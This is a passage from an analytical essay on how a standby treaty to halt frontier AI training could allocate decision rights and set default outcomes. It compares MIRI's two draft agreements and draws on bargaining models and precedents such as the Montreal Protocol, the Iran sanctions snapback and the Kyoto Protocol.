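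In their model, a group must decide whether to take an action that works only if every member takes part. Suppose there are 15 members, and the action brings each of them 10 but costs each supporter 6 and each opponent 17. With ten supporters, the supporters gain a net 40 and the five opponents lose a net 35, so the group should act. With nine, the supporters gain 36 and the opponents lose 42, so it should not. Members that do not yet know which side they will be on should therefore require ten votes, provided a court can make outvoted members comply.

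Without a court, an outvoted member can save 7 by refusing to take part, so it will comply only if future cooperation is worth at least that much. Suppose cooperation is worth an average of 1 to each member per decision, and each decision counts for δ times as much as the one before it. All future decisions are then worth δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 7 when δ is 0.875. Below that level the ten-vote rule fails, and the best rule that works is unanimity, because it never requires a member to act against its own interests. Raising the requirement from ten votes to 14 does not help, because an outvoted member still saves 7 by refusing.

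The weight δ is higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often. A majority rule is also easier to sustain when less is at stake. If opponents of a technical decision lost 12 from it instead of 17, refusing would reduce their loss by only 2, and a majority rule would work as long as δ was at least two thirds. With δ at 0.8, the group should decide technical questions by majority and sensitive ones unanimously. Maggi and Morelli note that the European Union does roughly this.

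A halt treaty could follow the same division. Activating the halt would be a rare decision with very high stakes, so it is poorly suited to a majority vote. Updating a list of approved chips would be routine and could be decided by majority. The drawback of unanimity is that it protects the status quo, which before activation is continued training.

The model also assumes that members do not know which side of future questions they will be on, but the United States and China have a fairly good idea. For members with unequal power, Maggi and Morelli suggest that the best rule may give vetoes only to the powerful members, because those members have less to lose if the organisation breaks up. They offer this as intuition, without proving it, but it suits a treaty in which a few states have most of the chips. In a version of the model where the action can work without everyone, the willing members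 go ahead on their own, which resembles MIRI's plan for a coalition.

### What a tribunal could settle

The treaty could instead give the right to an independent tribunal. Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, study how much of an incomplete trade agreement a court should be able to complete. According to Maggi's summary, the answer depends on how accurate the court's information is. If it is accurate enough, governments should leave gaps and let the court fill them. If it is moderately accurate, they should write vague terms and let the court interpret them. If it is poor, they should write vague or rigid terms and forbid the court to add anything. The court should never be able to override a clear term.

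A halt treaty's tribunal would have much better information on some questions than on others. With access to a data centre's records, it could work out fairly accurately how many operations a training run had used, so the treaty could leave the detailed counting rules to it. The tribunal would find it harder to judge whether a model counts as a narrow medical system, but it could interpret a general description in the treaty. It would have the least reliable information about whether training could safely resume, so by Maggi and Staiger's logic the treaty should not let it decide that.

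Governments may reject a tribunal's judgment even when the tribunal is well informed. Finke considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax a limit on AI. A state might weigh mass unemployment against more catastrophic harms differently from the council, or the states as a group might be more or less cautious than the experts. States would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join. Finke suggests the council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a specified set of technical problems.

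A tribunal might hear very few cases because its rulings are accurate. In Maggi and Staiger's model, the prospect of an accurate ruling can be enough to make governments behave, and disputes become more common as the tribunal becomes less accurate, because each side hopes to benefit from a mistake.

### Two drafts with opposite answers

MIRI has published two full draft agreements that assign decision rights differently. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives most decisions to a council of 15 states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, gives them to the United States and China.

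Neither draft is a standby treaty, because both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start. That limit is 1/120 of the compute used in the 35-day run described earlier. The annotations to the book's draft advise against merely keeping the option to halt later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The November paper sketches a gradual path on which the two powers would test verification before they stopped training, but it presents this as one hypothetical route and includes no separate activation step. To turn either draft into a standby treaty, governments would have to add a clause on who can activate it, and the council's voting rule would be the obvious starting point.

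| Decision | Book's draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room to add others |
| Most council decisions | Majority, with a quorum of ten | Consensus |
| Urgent change to a threshold | Director-General acts at once for 30 days, then a majority must approve | Director-General acts at once for 30 days, then both powers must approve |
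| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Can start if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exceptions for larger runs | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either power vetoes |
| Inspection of a suspicious site | Majority | Consensus |
| Sharing the costs | All parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay on a scale they set themselves |
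| Amending the treaty | No party may object | The two powers agree, and the change applies to everyone |

Under the book's draft, six votes are enough to make a decision if only ten members attend, and fewer are enough if some abstain. The five permanent members can't prevent a decision by staying away, because the ten elected states make a quorum without them. So six elected states could change the training threshold while the United States and China were both absent in protest. A halt depends most on those two powers, and Maggi and Morelli's model suggests they would be the hardest to hold to a decision that went against them.

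The November draft prevents this by giving both powers a veto, but the veto also protects either power when its own conduct is in question. Both must consent to a challenge inspection, which lets inspectors into a suspected site, and to a council finding that a party has broken the agreement. Because the draft does not require the accused power to stand aside, China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Texas. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each power's own intelligence work. It also lets any party take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, without asking the council first.

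The November draft also gives the two powers more of the information, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to them. Under the book's draft, the agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives the agency's staff more real authority over the council, because council members would often vote on evidence the staff had selected.

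The November draft's rules for smaller training runs would create a new opportunity for hold-up. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the annotations to the book's draft, so many universities and medium-sized companies could do one. An American and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve it in writing. Suppose a hospital in Brazil wanted to train a diagnostic model worth 10 to the country. If all three states were essential to a deal, Brazil could expect to keep only a third of the 10.

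States outside the council would have little recourse. The two powers could amend the agreement without them, and a state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. On paper, such a state would fare very badly if it refused the two powers' terms, so they could impose a great deal on it. A government that foresaw this would hesitate to join.

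According to the paper, states with particular leverage over AI might join the council later. A seat would protect them, but each new member would add another veto. With three vetoes instead of two, a state whose preparation helps everyone would expect to recover a third of that preparation's value instead of half. The book's draft has the opposite problem, because the Netherlands and South Korea would have to win elections to get a vote. Under both drafts, Taiwan, which makes almost all AI chips, would accept the rules without becoming a party.

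### An urgent change, step by step

Suppose a new algorithm makes a training run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP was before. With 1,000 chips of the kind described at the start, a developer could finish a run just below the current limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Some states are frightened and want to cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP immediately.

Both drafts let the Director-General do this on the first day if waiting would pose a security risk. The Director-General is less secure under the November draft, because each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The wording doesn't make clear whether a member can do so during the 30 days or only at the end. If a veto takes effect immediately, the Director-General can act only as long as neither power objects. The book's draft gives no single member a veto, and removing its Director-General takes a two-thirds vote.

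The bargaining is about what happens after day 30, when the change needs the council's approval to stay in force. The default outcome determines what applies without that approval. Suppose keeping the lower limit creates a surplus of 60.

Under the book's draft, the council spends 24 hours seeking consensus and then votes. If all 15 members attend, with seven in favour, five against and three undecided, the supporters need one more vote and can get it from any of the three. If the seven bargain as a bloc, each undecided state has a Shapley value of 5 and the bloc has 45. But if only one state is undecided, it can expect 30. That state could have hardly any chips, since every vote counts the same.

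Under the November draft, the United States needs China's consent for the change, no matter how many other states support it. With an even split, China gets 30, and one of the two powers can demand that much every time.

The book's draft lets a majority outvote the pivotal state, but this solves the problem only if that state would rather accept the change than leave. State B gets 60 from the halt and 40 if it leaves. If the lower limit reduces B's payoff by 15, B still gets 45 and will stay, so the majority pays it nothing. If the limit reduces B's payoff by 25, B gets only 35 and will leave unless the others pay it more than 5. Majority voting therefore saves the supporters money on moderate changes. On drastic ones, they may have to pay undecided states for their votes and then pay B to stay.

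B would also have reason to resist moderate changes, because if it accepts a loss of 15 today, the majority may ask for another 15 next month. Governments that care about precedent may refuse even small losses they could easily bear. The calculation for a single vote leaves out this concern.

The same procedure could raise the limit as well as lower it. Under the book's draft, a majority of the council could approve a higher training threshold even if a minority thought this would be disastrous. The November draft is safer in this respect because one cautious power can block a permanent increase. A standby treaty could combine the two by letting a majority tighten a limit but requiring the main powers to agree to loosen it.

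### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, already makes it easier to tighten a limit than to amend the treaty. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the timetable for listed chemicals, and an adjustment binds every party without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

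The parties must first try to agree by consensus. As a last resort they can vote, and an adjustment then needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so either group can block it but no single state can. The original 1987 text instead required the two thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more weight.

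The parties have used this power often. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of chemicals it controlled, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They have made several more adjustments since, all by consensus.

This is good evidence that governments will accept binding changes to a treaty's numbers without a right to opt out of each one. It is weaker evidence that they would obey if outvoted, because the parties have never tested that. A hopeful explanation, based on Maggi and Staiger's model, is that the possibility of a vote helps bring reluctant states to a consensus. But the parties may also have avoided voting because they doubted that the losers would comply.

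The Montreal procedure is far too slow for a crisis. The secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and an adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. In that year, a developer could complete ten of the 35-day training runs. A halt treaty could use this procedure to keep its threshold up to date during the standby period, when a few months matter less, but it would need a faster one after activation.

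### The euro area's emergency vote

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro area governments in financial trouble, normally makes its main lending decisions by mutual agreement, so one member voting against can block a loan. To allow faster action, Article 4(4) of its treaty lets these decisions pass with 85% of the votes cast if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.

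Members vote in proportion to the capital they have subscribed. Germany has more than a quarter of the votes, France about a fifth and Italy more than a sixth, so each can still block a loan alone. Finland, with less than 2%, loses its veto in an emergency. The rule removes small members' hold-up power without requiring large members, whose money the ESM can't replace, to accept being outvoted.

Two other features of the ESM's procedure would suit a halt treaty. The institutions that declare the emergency do not vote on the loan, whereas in MIRI's drafts the Director-General both judges that a change is urgent and makes it. The ESM must also move money into a separate reserve to cover the risks of any loan approved this way, which gives outvoted members some protection.

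The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) lent to Spain, Cyprus and Greece without using its emergency vote, so the main evidence for that vote is that seventeen governments agreed in advance to give up their vetoes, only in emergencies. But those governments already shared a currency and a court, the EU's Court of Justice, which can settle disputes under the ESM treaty. No similar institution could compel the United States or China to comply.

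A halt treaty might weight votes by data-centre capacity instead of capital. On the 2026 figures from Everlyn and colleagues, the United States would have about 50% of the votes and China about 22%. If decisions needed 85% of the votes, either country could block one alone. No other country could, but the rest of Asia could if it voted with Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This would resemble the November draft but give other countries some protection.

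The weights would also encourage states to build more data centres, since each new one would bring more votes. Fixing the weights on the day of signature would remove that incentive during the standby period, but governments that expected a treaty would still have a reason to build as many as they could before signing.

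## What applies if no agreement is reached

A state that refuses to settle a deferred term gets the default outcome, so changing the default changes how much others must pay that state to agree. In the two-state example, a halt is worth 100 to A and 60 to B. Training continued by default, and A had to pay B 30 to prevent it.

Suppose the treaty instead contains provisional halt terms, which apply from activation until the two states agree on something better. They might resemble the limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would let people keep using existing AI systems. Provisional terms would be cruder than a negotiated halt, so assume they are worth 80 to A and 50 to B.

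| | Default: training continues | Default: provisional halt terms |
|---|---:|---:|
| A's disagreement payoff | 20 | 80 |
| B's disagreement payoff | 40 | 50 |
| Surplus | 100 | 30 |
| A's result | 70 | 95 |
| B's result | 90 | 65 |
| A's payment to B | 30 | 5 |

The halt is worth the same as before, but A pays 25 less because a breakdown in the talks would now hurt it much less.

The provisional terms also make it worthwhile for A to build its verification system, which costs 30 and raises the value of a halt to A by 50. Suppose 40 of that 50 survives under the provisional terms, since inspectors could use most of the system to check them. If A builds it, A's disagreement payoff rises to 120 and the surplus becomes 210 − 170 = 40, so A gets 120 + 20 = 140. That is 45 more than A would get without the system, which exceeds the cost of 30, so A builds it. When the default was continued training,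 A did not build it because it would have kept only 25 of the gain.

This calculation treats activation as certain. A pays for the equipment during the standby period and benefits only if a crisis comes, so the investment is worthwhile only if the chance of activation is above two thirds. Even a state that kept the whole 50 would need a chance above 60%. Provisional terms can remove most of the hold-up problem, but they don't give a government enough reason to prepare for a crisis it doesn't expect.

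The default can matter more than the procedure for reaching a decision. Suppose one of two states, A or B, can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If training continues by default, A gets 120 when it makes the offer and 20 when B does, a difference of 100. If provisional terms apply by default, A gets 110 when it makes the offer and 80 when B does, a difference of 30.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, found the same effect in majority votes on local budgets. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal, and if voters reject it, a fallback budget applies. Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. With a fallback of 80, the official can get 120 approved. With a fallback of zero and the same voting rule, the official can get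 200, because the voters' only alternative is to spend nothing.

### Who gains by stalling

Drafters can choose among several kinds of default, and each rewards different states for dragging out the talks.

| Default | What happens without agreement | Who gains by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old rule | A recent change lapses | States that opposed the change |
| Expiry | The limit ends | States that want to train freely |
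| Continuation | The present limit stays | States content with the present limit |
| Tacit acceptance | A proposed change takes effect unless a state objects in time | States that support the change |
| Unwelcome default | Something applies that every party dislikes | The state that dislikes it least |

In both of MIRI's drafts, an emergency change to the training threshold lapses unless the council approves it within 30 days, so a state that wants the old threshold back only has to keep the council from deciding. If the talks then continue for two more months, a developer with 1,000 of the chips described earlier can finish two training runs just under 10²⁴ FLOP.

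If the lower limit instead stayed in force until the council lifted it, a power with a veto could no longer demand 30 for agreeing to keep it, because refusing would not restore the old limit. But if the alarm proved false and lifting the limit were worth 20, a cautious power could ask for 10 in return for agreeing to lift it.

The better default depends on whether it is worse to let a justified limit lapse or to keep a needless one. Suppose settling the matter takes a month, a month of training in a real emergency does 50 units of harm, and a month of needless restriction does 5. Letting the limit lapse is then better only if fewer than one in eleven emergency orders are justified.

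### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The clearest example of a default that defeats a veto is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could veto any new sanctions, so Security Council Resolution 2231 made the return of the old ones the default. Once a participant notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). Any permanent member could veto that resolution, but doing so would only help to bring the sanctions back.

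France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19 the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes and got four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. A week later, a proposal by China and Russia to extend the deal's ten-year term by six months failed by the same count. The Council's old sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

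During those 30 days, delay worked against Iran. The British ambassador said the three governments had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on September 9, but France complained that Iran still had not disclosed where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deadline probably helped to produce this concession, but it did not lead to a settlement.

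The Europeans also had a deadline, because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18, 2025, which would have made the relief permanent. To complete the 30-day period in time, they had to give notice by about September 18. Iran could gain by waiting before they gave notice, but any delay after that brought the sanctions closer.

Russia and Iran rejected the whole procedure. Russia argued that the three governments had skipped the deal's process for settling disputes and had broken the deal themselves, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

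The mechanism had already failed once, in a dispute over who could use it. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and most of the Council's members refused to recognise the attempt. The British argument was stronger in 2025 because the three governments had never left the deal. But although the drafters had removed Russia's power to block the sanctions in a vote, they could not make Russia enforce them.

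The two-state example has the same weakness. If A thinks there is only an even chance that both states will obey the provisional terms, the expected disagreement payoffs are 50 for A and 45 for B. The surplus is then 65, A gets 82.5, and the payment rises from 5 to 17.5. B has some reason to obey, because the provisional terms are worth 50 to it and open training is worth 40. But it might do better by training secretly while A complied, so the provisional terms need inspection as much as the final agreement does.

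A halt treaty could use a snapback to restore limits that the parties had relaxed. Any major party could allege a violation, and the limits would return unless the council voted to keep them relaxed. The notice period would have to be much shorter than the Iran deal's 30 days, because a developer could complete 86% of the 35-day training run in that time. The drafters would also have to specify what evidence a complaint needs, because otherwise a state that had fallen behind could use a complaint to stop a rival.

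### The seabed authority's two-year rule

A default can also act as a deadline for writing a term the parties left for later. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. It has rules for exploration but has never finished its rules for commercial mining, which suits opponents of mining. By July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

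A 1994 agreement lets a member state whose company intends to apply for a mining permit ask the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to complete the rules within two years (annex, section 1, paragraph 15). If the ISA misses the deadline and an application is pending, its council must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under whatever rules exist by then.

Nauru, now called the Republic of Naoero, invoked the rule on June 25, 2021, on behalf of Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The request took effect on July 9, which put the deadline in July 2023 (*Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining*, 2022). The ISA did not adopt rules by then and has still not approved any mining.

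One reason is that the default is unclear. A council might be free to refuse an application that it must "consider", but perhaps not one that it must "approve". Legal experts quoted in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* add that the ISA can't lawfully approve mining until it has rules for sharing the benefits. A company relying on the two-year rule would therefore risk years of litigation.

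In 2025 the company also asked the United States, through another subsidiary, for permits covering many of the same areas. The United States has never joined the law of the sea convention, and a 1980 American law lets officials issue such permits, though its legality under international law is disputed. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported in July that officials had not yet decided whether to grant the permits.

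That month the ISA's council again failed to finish the rules and will resume work in March 2027. Members still disagree about how to share the benefits and whether the rules cover only nodules, the mineral-rich lumps on the seabed, or other deposits as well. The council did extend by five years the 15-year exploration contract that Nauru Ocean Resources signed on July 22, 2011, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026). The ISA is also investigating whether the company's approach to Washington broke its obligations. On July 18 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea allowed that inquiry to continue, provided it respects the company's right to due process.

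The two-year rule may have sped up the drafting. The council had a single text of all the draft rules by March 2024 and finished a second reading in July 2025. But negotiators had been working on the rules since at least 2014, and nobody can say how fast they would have worked without Nauru's request.

There is better evidence that the missing rules discourage investment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many exploration companies have spent much less than they projected and blame the lack of rules for mining. Companies have an interest in blaming their regulator, but the theory of hold-up predicts that investors will spend less when they don't know the terms on which they will earn a return.

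The American permits are the more worrying example for a halt treaty. A default affects bargaining only if the parties can't do better by bypassing it. Provisional limits on training would have little force if a developer could move its work to a country outside the treaty, unless the parties could also deny that country chips.

### Ninety days to object

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses tacit acceptance to update its schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the treaty, and its 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to adopt a proposed change. If the Council recommends adoption, the change counts as approved under Article XV unless a state objects within 90 days, so opponents can't block it by staying silent. If a state does object, the next conference of all the parties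 decides.

On October 16, 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of nerve agents, widely known as Novichoks. An attacker had used one in Salisbury, England, that March. The Executive Council recommended the change on January 14, 2019, and Russia objected on April 10, a few days before the deadline. In the meantime, the council had rejected a list of chemicals that Russia had proposed. Russia called the Western proposal scientifically substandard and suggested treating the two proposals "as a package", according to Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*.

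The four countries held talks that summer, and in September Russia submitted a modified list. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision that adopted the list, notes that Russia had taken account of the Director-General's technical evaluation. On November 27 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position after the other states accepted the Russian alternative. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020, 600 days after the first proposal.

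This looks like a mild case of hold-up. Russia withheld its agreement to something the others wanted until they gave it something in return. But it got a longer list of nerve agents, which the others may have welcomed once Russia had revised it. Russia's leverage was also limited. The convention lets a two-thirds majority decide a matter of substance if the conference can't reach consensus, so Russia's objection could delay the change but not necessarily stop it.

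The objection delayed the change by about eight months, as it could otherwise have taken effect around October 2019. The delay did little harm because, as Arms Control Today noted, the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on the list. During the dispute, Novichoks were exempt only from the rules on declaration and inspection.

A halt treaty could copy this arrangement by banning the kinds of system it is meant to prevent and updating the technical thresholds by tacit acceptance. An objection would delay a threshold update but would not make dangerous training legal. The ban would be harder to apply than the one on chemical weapons, because a nerve agent found in an English town has no plausible peaceful use, while a developer can argue for months that a powerful model is harmless.

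### Defaults that nobody wants

Drafters might also choose a default that the parties will dislike enough to replace. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the name "penalty default" for a rule that lawmakers choose because the parties would not want it, so that they will write their own. In one of their examples, from American sales law, a court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but will treat a missing quantity as zero. Anyone who wants an enforceable contract therefore has to state the quantity.

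A halt treaty's version might be a shutdown of all large data centres, including those running existing AI services, until the parties agree on cost sharing. Suppose the shutdown is worth 40 to A and −20 to B, because B depends more on those services. The surplus from agreeing is then 140, A gets 110, and B now pays A 10. Both states dislike the shutdown, but B dislikes it more, so the payment shifts in A's favour.

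B could avoid the shutdown by leaving the treaty. If withdrawal brings back open training, B gets 40 by leaving and −20 by staying. A knows this, so the threat of a shutdown no longer affects the bargaining, and the payment goes back to 30. The provisional halt terms do not have this problem, because both states prefer them to open training. A default that a state likes less than leaving works only if the treaty can delay or penalize withdrawal.

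Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, doubts that penalty defaults suit gaps the parties left on purpose. Penalty defaults make sense when one party could easily have filled the gap but did not. But when the parties failed to agree and deliberately left a term open, each meant to keep the power to approve or reject what fills it, and they lose that power if they know which term a court will impose.

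Ben-Shahar proposes letting either party enforce the contract, but only on the terms most favourable to the other. Suppose a landlord and a tenant leave the rent open, and reasonable rents run from $3,000 to $5,000 a month. The tenant could enforce the lease by paying $5,000, and the landlord could enforce it by accepting $3,000.

In the two-state example, suppose reasonable payments from A to B run from 0 to 20. A could then insist on the halt by paying 20, which gives each state 80. This option would cap what B could demand at 20 instead of 30. B could insist on the halt by accepting nothing, which gives A 100 and B 60. But each state would rather the other insisted first, so both might wait while training continued. Ben-Shahar also wrote about American contracts, where a judge can decide which terms are reasonable. A halt treaty would need someone the states trusted to do that quickly.

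### The duty to negotiate and the law on coercion

If a treaty requires the parties to negotiate a deferred term, they must do so in good faith under international law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if a party insists on its own position without considering any change. But an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement, as the court's predecessor said in 1931 in a railway dispute between Lithuania and Poland. If B attends every meeting, makes offers and explains why it wants 30, it has probably met its obligation.

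The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. When governments negotiated the convention in 1968 and 1969, a group of developing countries wanted to extend this rule to economic and political pressure. Western governments resisted, and the conference left the rule unchanged but condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. Most lawyers therefore doubt that economic pressure alone makes a treaty void.

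If China signed a halt because the United States had threatened to cut off its chips, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, China would have difficulty getting out of it by claiming coercion. But the agreement would be void if China signed it to avoid an unlawful missile strike on its data centres. This creates a problem for the military strikes that MIRI's November draft permits. A state that accepted new terms under threat of such a strike could later claim that the terms had never bound it, and the validity of that claim would depend on whether the strike would have been lawful.

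Neither rule prevents ordinary hold-up. A pivotal state that simply withholds its consent has not threatened force, and international law usually leaves it free to refuse.

### Would a tough default keep states out?

A default that protects A leaves B worse off, and B can refuse to sign. If neither state invests, the provisional terms reduce B's result from 90 to 65. A gains the 25 that B loses, so A would have to give up its whole gain to compensate B fully at signing.

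The verification system changes this calculation. With provisional terms, A builds it and ends up with 110 after the cost, while B gets 70. Without them, A gets 70 and B gets 90. A therefore gains 40 from the terms and B loses 20, so if A pays B 30 at signing, each ends up 10 better off. It is much easier to get both sides to agree to a tough default when it leads to useful preparation than when it only lowers the price.

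Drafters can also make the default less harsh for B. If the provisional terms let B continue more of its permitted research, raising their value to B from 50 to 60, A's payment in the crisis would rise only from 5 to 10.

The historical cases give limited guidance. Iran accepted the snapback in 2015, which suggests that a state may join despite a harsh default if it gets enough in return. But the permanent members of the Security Council designed that default to apply to another state. The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what the United States and China would face, since its members agreed that they could be bound if they stayed silent, but kept the right to object. I expect great powers would accept provisional limits that apply equally to both much more readily than a default aimed at one of them.

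Signing early helps too. Suppose each state thinks it is equally likely to end up in A's position or B's. Each then expects an average of 90 with the provisional terms and 80 without them, so both would sign without any payment. As the United States and China learn which of them a crisis would alarm more, one will become less willing to accept the terms.

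## What happened when treaties left hard terms for later

Governments have often signed agreements with a hard term missing. When a state later refuses a proposed term, it is easy to confuse plain disagreement with hold-up. A state that simply disagrees would be worse off under the term, while a state engaged in hold-up would gain from it but refuses because the others have already invested in the agreement and will make concessions to save it.

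One demand can combine compensation with hold-up. Suppose that in the two-state example a halt is worth only 30 to B, which gets 40 if training continues. The surplus is 130 − 60 = 70, so with an even split A pays B 45. Of that, 10 compensates B for its loss from the halt. The other 35 is B's share of the surplus, and it is hold-up to the extent that A's earlier preparations created that surplus.

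A handful of famous cases is a poor sample and probably makes the record look worse than it is. Few people write about it when governments fill a gap without trouble, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol have done several times with their timetables. A halt would also require far faster negotiations than those described here.

### The army the United Nations never got

The League of Nations had no forces of its own, and the UN Charter's drafters wanted the Security Council to have some. Article 43 obliges every member to make troops, assistance and facilities available when the Council calls for them. The drafters left the numbers, types, readiness and location of these forces to special agreements, which the Council was to negotiate "as soon as possible". They also left open who would command the forces.

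Early in 1946 the Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff, to work out the principles. Any of the five could block the result. By April 1947 they had agreed on 25 of 41 draft articles (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*).

The permanent members disagreed over what each should contribute. The Soviet Union demanded forces of equal size and composition from all five. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, which would let one country send mostly ships and another mostly soldiers. The United Nations' *Article 43*, a record of how the Council has applied the article, notes that the Soviet Union accepted two other articles, on the overall size of the force, only on condition that the other members accepted equal contributions.

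The Council last discussed the plan on July 15, 1947. The item stayed on its list of pending business for another 50 years, and no state has ever concluded an agreement under Article 43. When interest revived in the 1990s, Russia was the most enthusiastic permanent member, while the United States and the United Kingdom were reluctant.

No state had yet raised forces for the Council, so there was little investment to exploit through hold-up, although accepting one article only in return for another resembles it. The two governments also disagreed about the substance of the proposals. The Soviet government expected unequal contributions to favour its Western rivals, and the American government expected a rule of equality to discourage countries with small armed forces from contributing. Levin also mentions the view that governments did not want to give up control of their troops, in which case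 there may never have been a surplus to bargain over.

The gap lasted because the permanent members could tolerate it. Article 106 provides for them to consult on joint action until the special agreements exist. The Council later found another substitute, authorising coalitions of willing states, as it did in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. The Council has to find volunteers for each operation, but each permanent member keeps its veto.

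The countries that send peacekeepers have done less well. Article 44 would give them a vote on how the Council uses their forces, but the United Nations notes that Articles 44 to 47 all presuppose the missing agreements. In July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors to UN peacekeeping had a seat on the Council. A gap in a halt treaty could also make other clauses useless. For example, if the parties never agreed on who would supply the inspectors, a detailed clause on how to respond to the inspectors' findings would have no effect.

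### Russia's price for the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, but left open many of the rules for meeting the limits. One of the hardest questions was how much credit a country could claim for the carbon that its managed forests absorbed. Negotiators gave themselves until November 2000 to finish the rules. They failed to agree at that month's meeting in The Hague, largely because the European Union would not accept the generous forest credits that the United States and several other countries wanted.

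The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it. The United States accounted for 36.1% of those emissions, so its absence made the 55% threshold much harder to reach without some of the remaining countries.

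| | Share of 1990 emissions | Share left if it alone stayed out | Share left if it and the United States stayed out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| European Union | 24.2% | 75.8% | 39.7% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 82.6% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 91.5% | 55.4% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 96.7% | 60.6% |

After the United States withdrew, Russia could stop the protocol alone. Japan could stop it only if Australia, with 2.1%, stayed out too, because without Japan the others would still have had 55.4%. Australia did refuse to ratify in 2002. The European Union could also have blocked the protocol, but it was leading the effort to save it. According to the United Nations, the American withdrawal "galvanized the determination" of the protocol's supporters. This rescued the talks, but it also showed Russia and Japan how badly the supporters wanted a deal.

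In Bonn that July, governments set a ceiling on each country's forest credits. They started from a rule that counted 15% of the carbon absorbed, up to 3% of a country's base-year emissions, and then made allowances for national circumstances. Japan's ceiling was 13 million tonnes of carbon a year, which was nearly 4% of its base-year emissions, while its whole target was a 6% cut. Canada got 12 million tonnes and Russia 17.63 million.

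Russia then asked for more. On November 9, the last scheduled day of a conference in Marrakesh, the meeting's president proposed a decision for Russia alone, the United Nations' *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001). The final text, the Conference of the Parties' *Décision 12/CP.7*, refers to Russia's submission about its own figure. The decision raised the ceiling to 33 million tonnes of carbon, which allowed Russia credit for about 56 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

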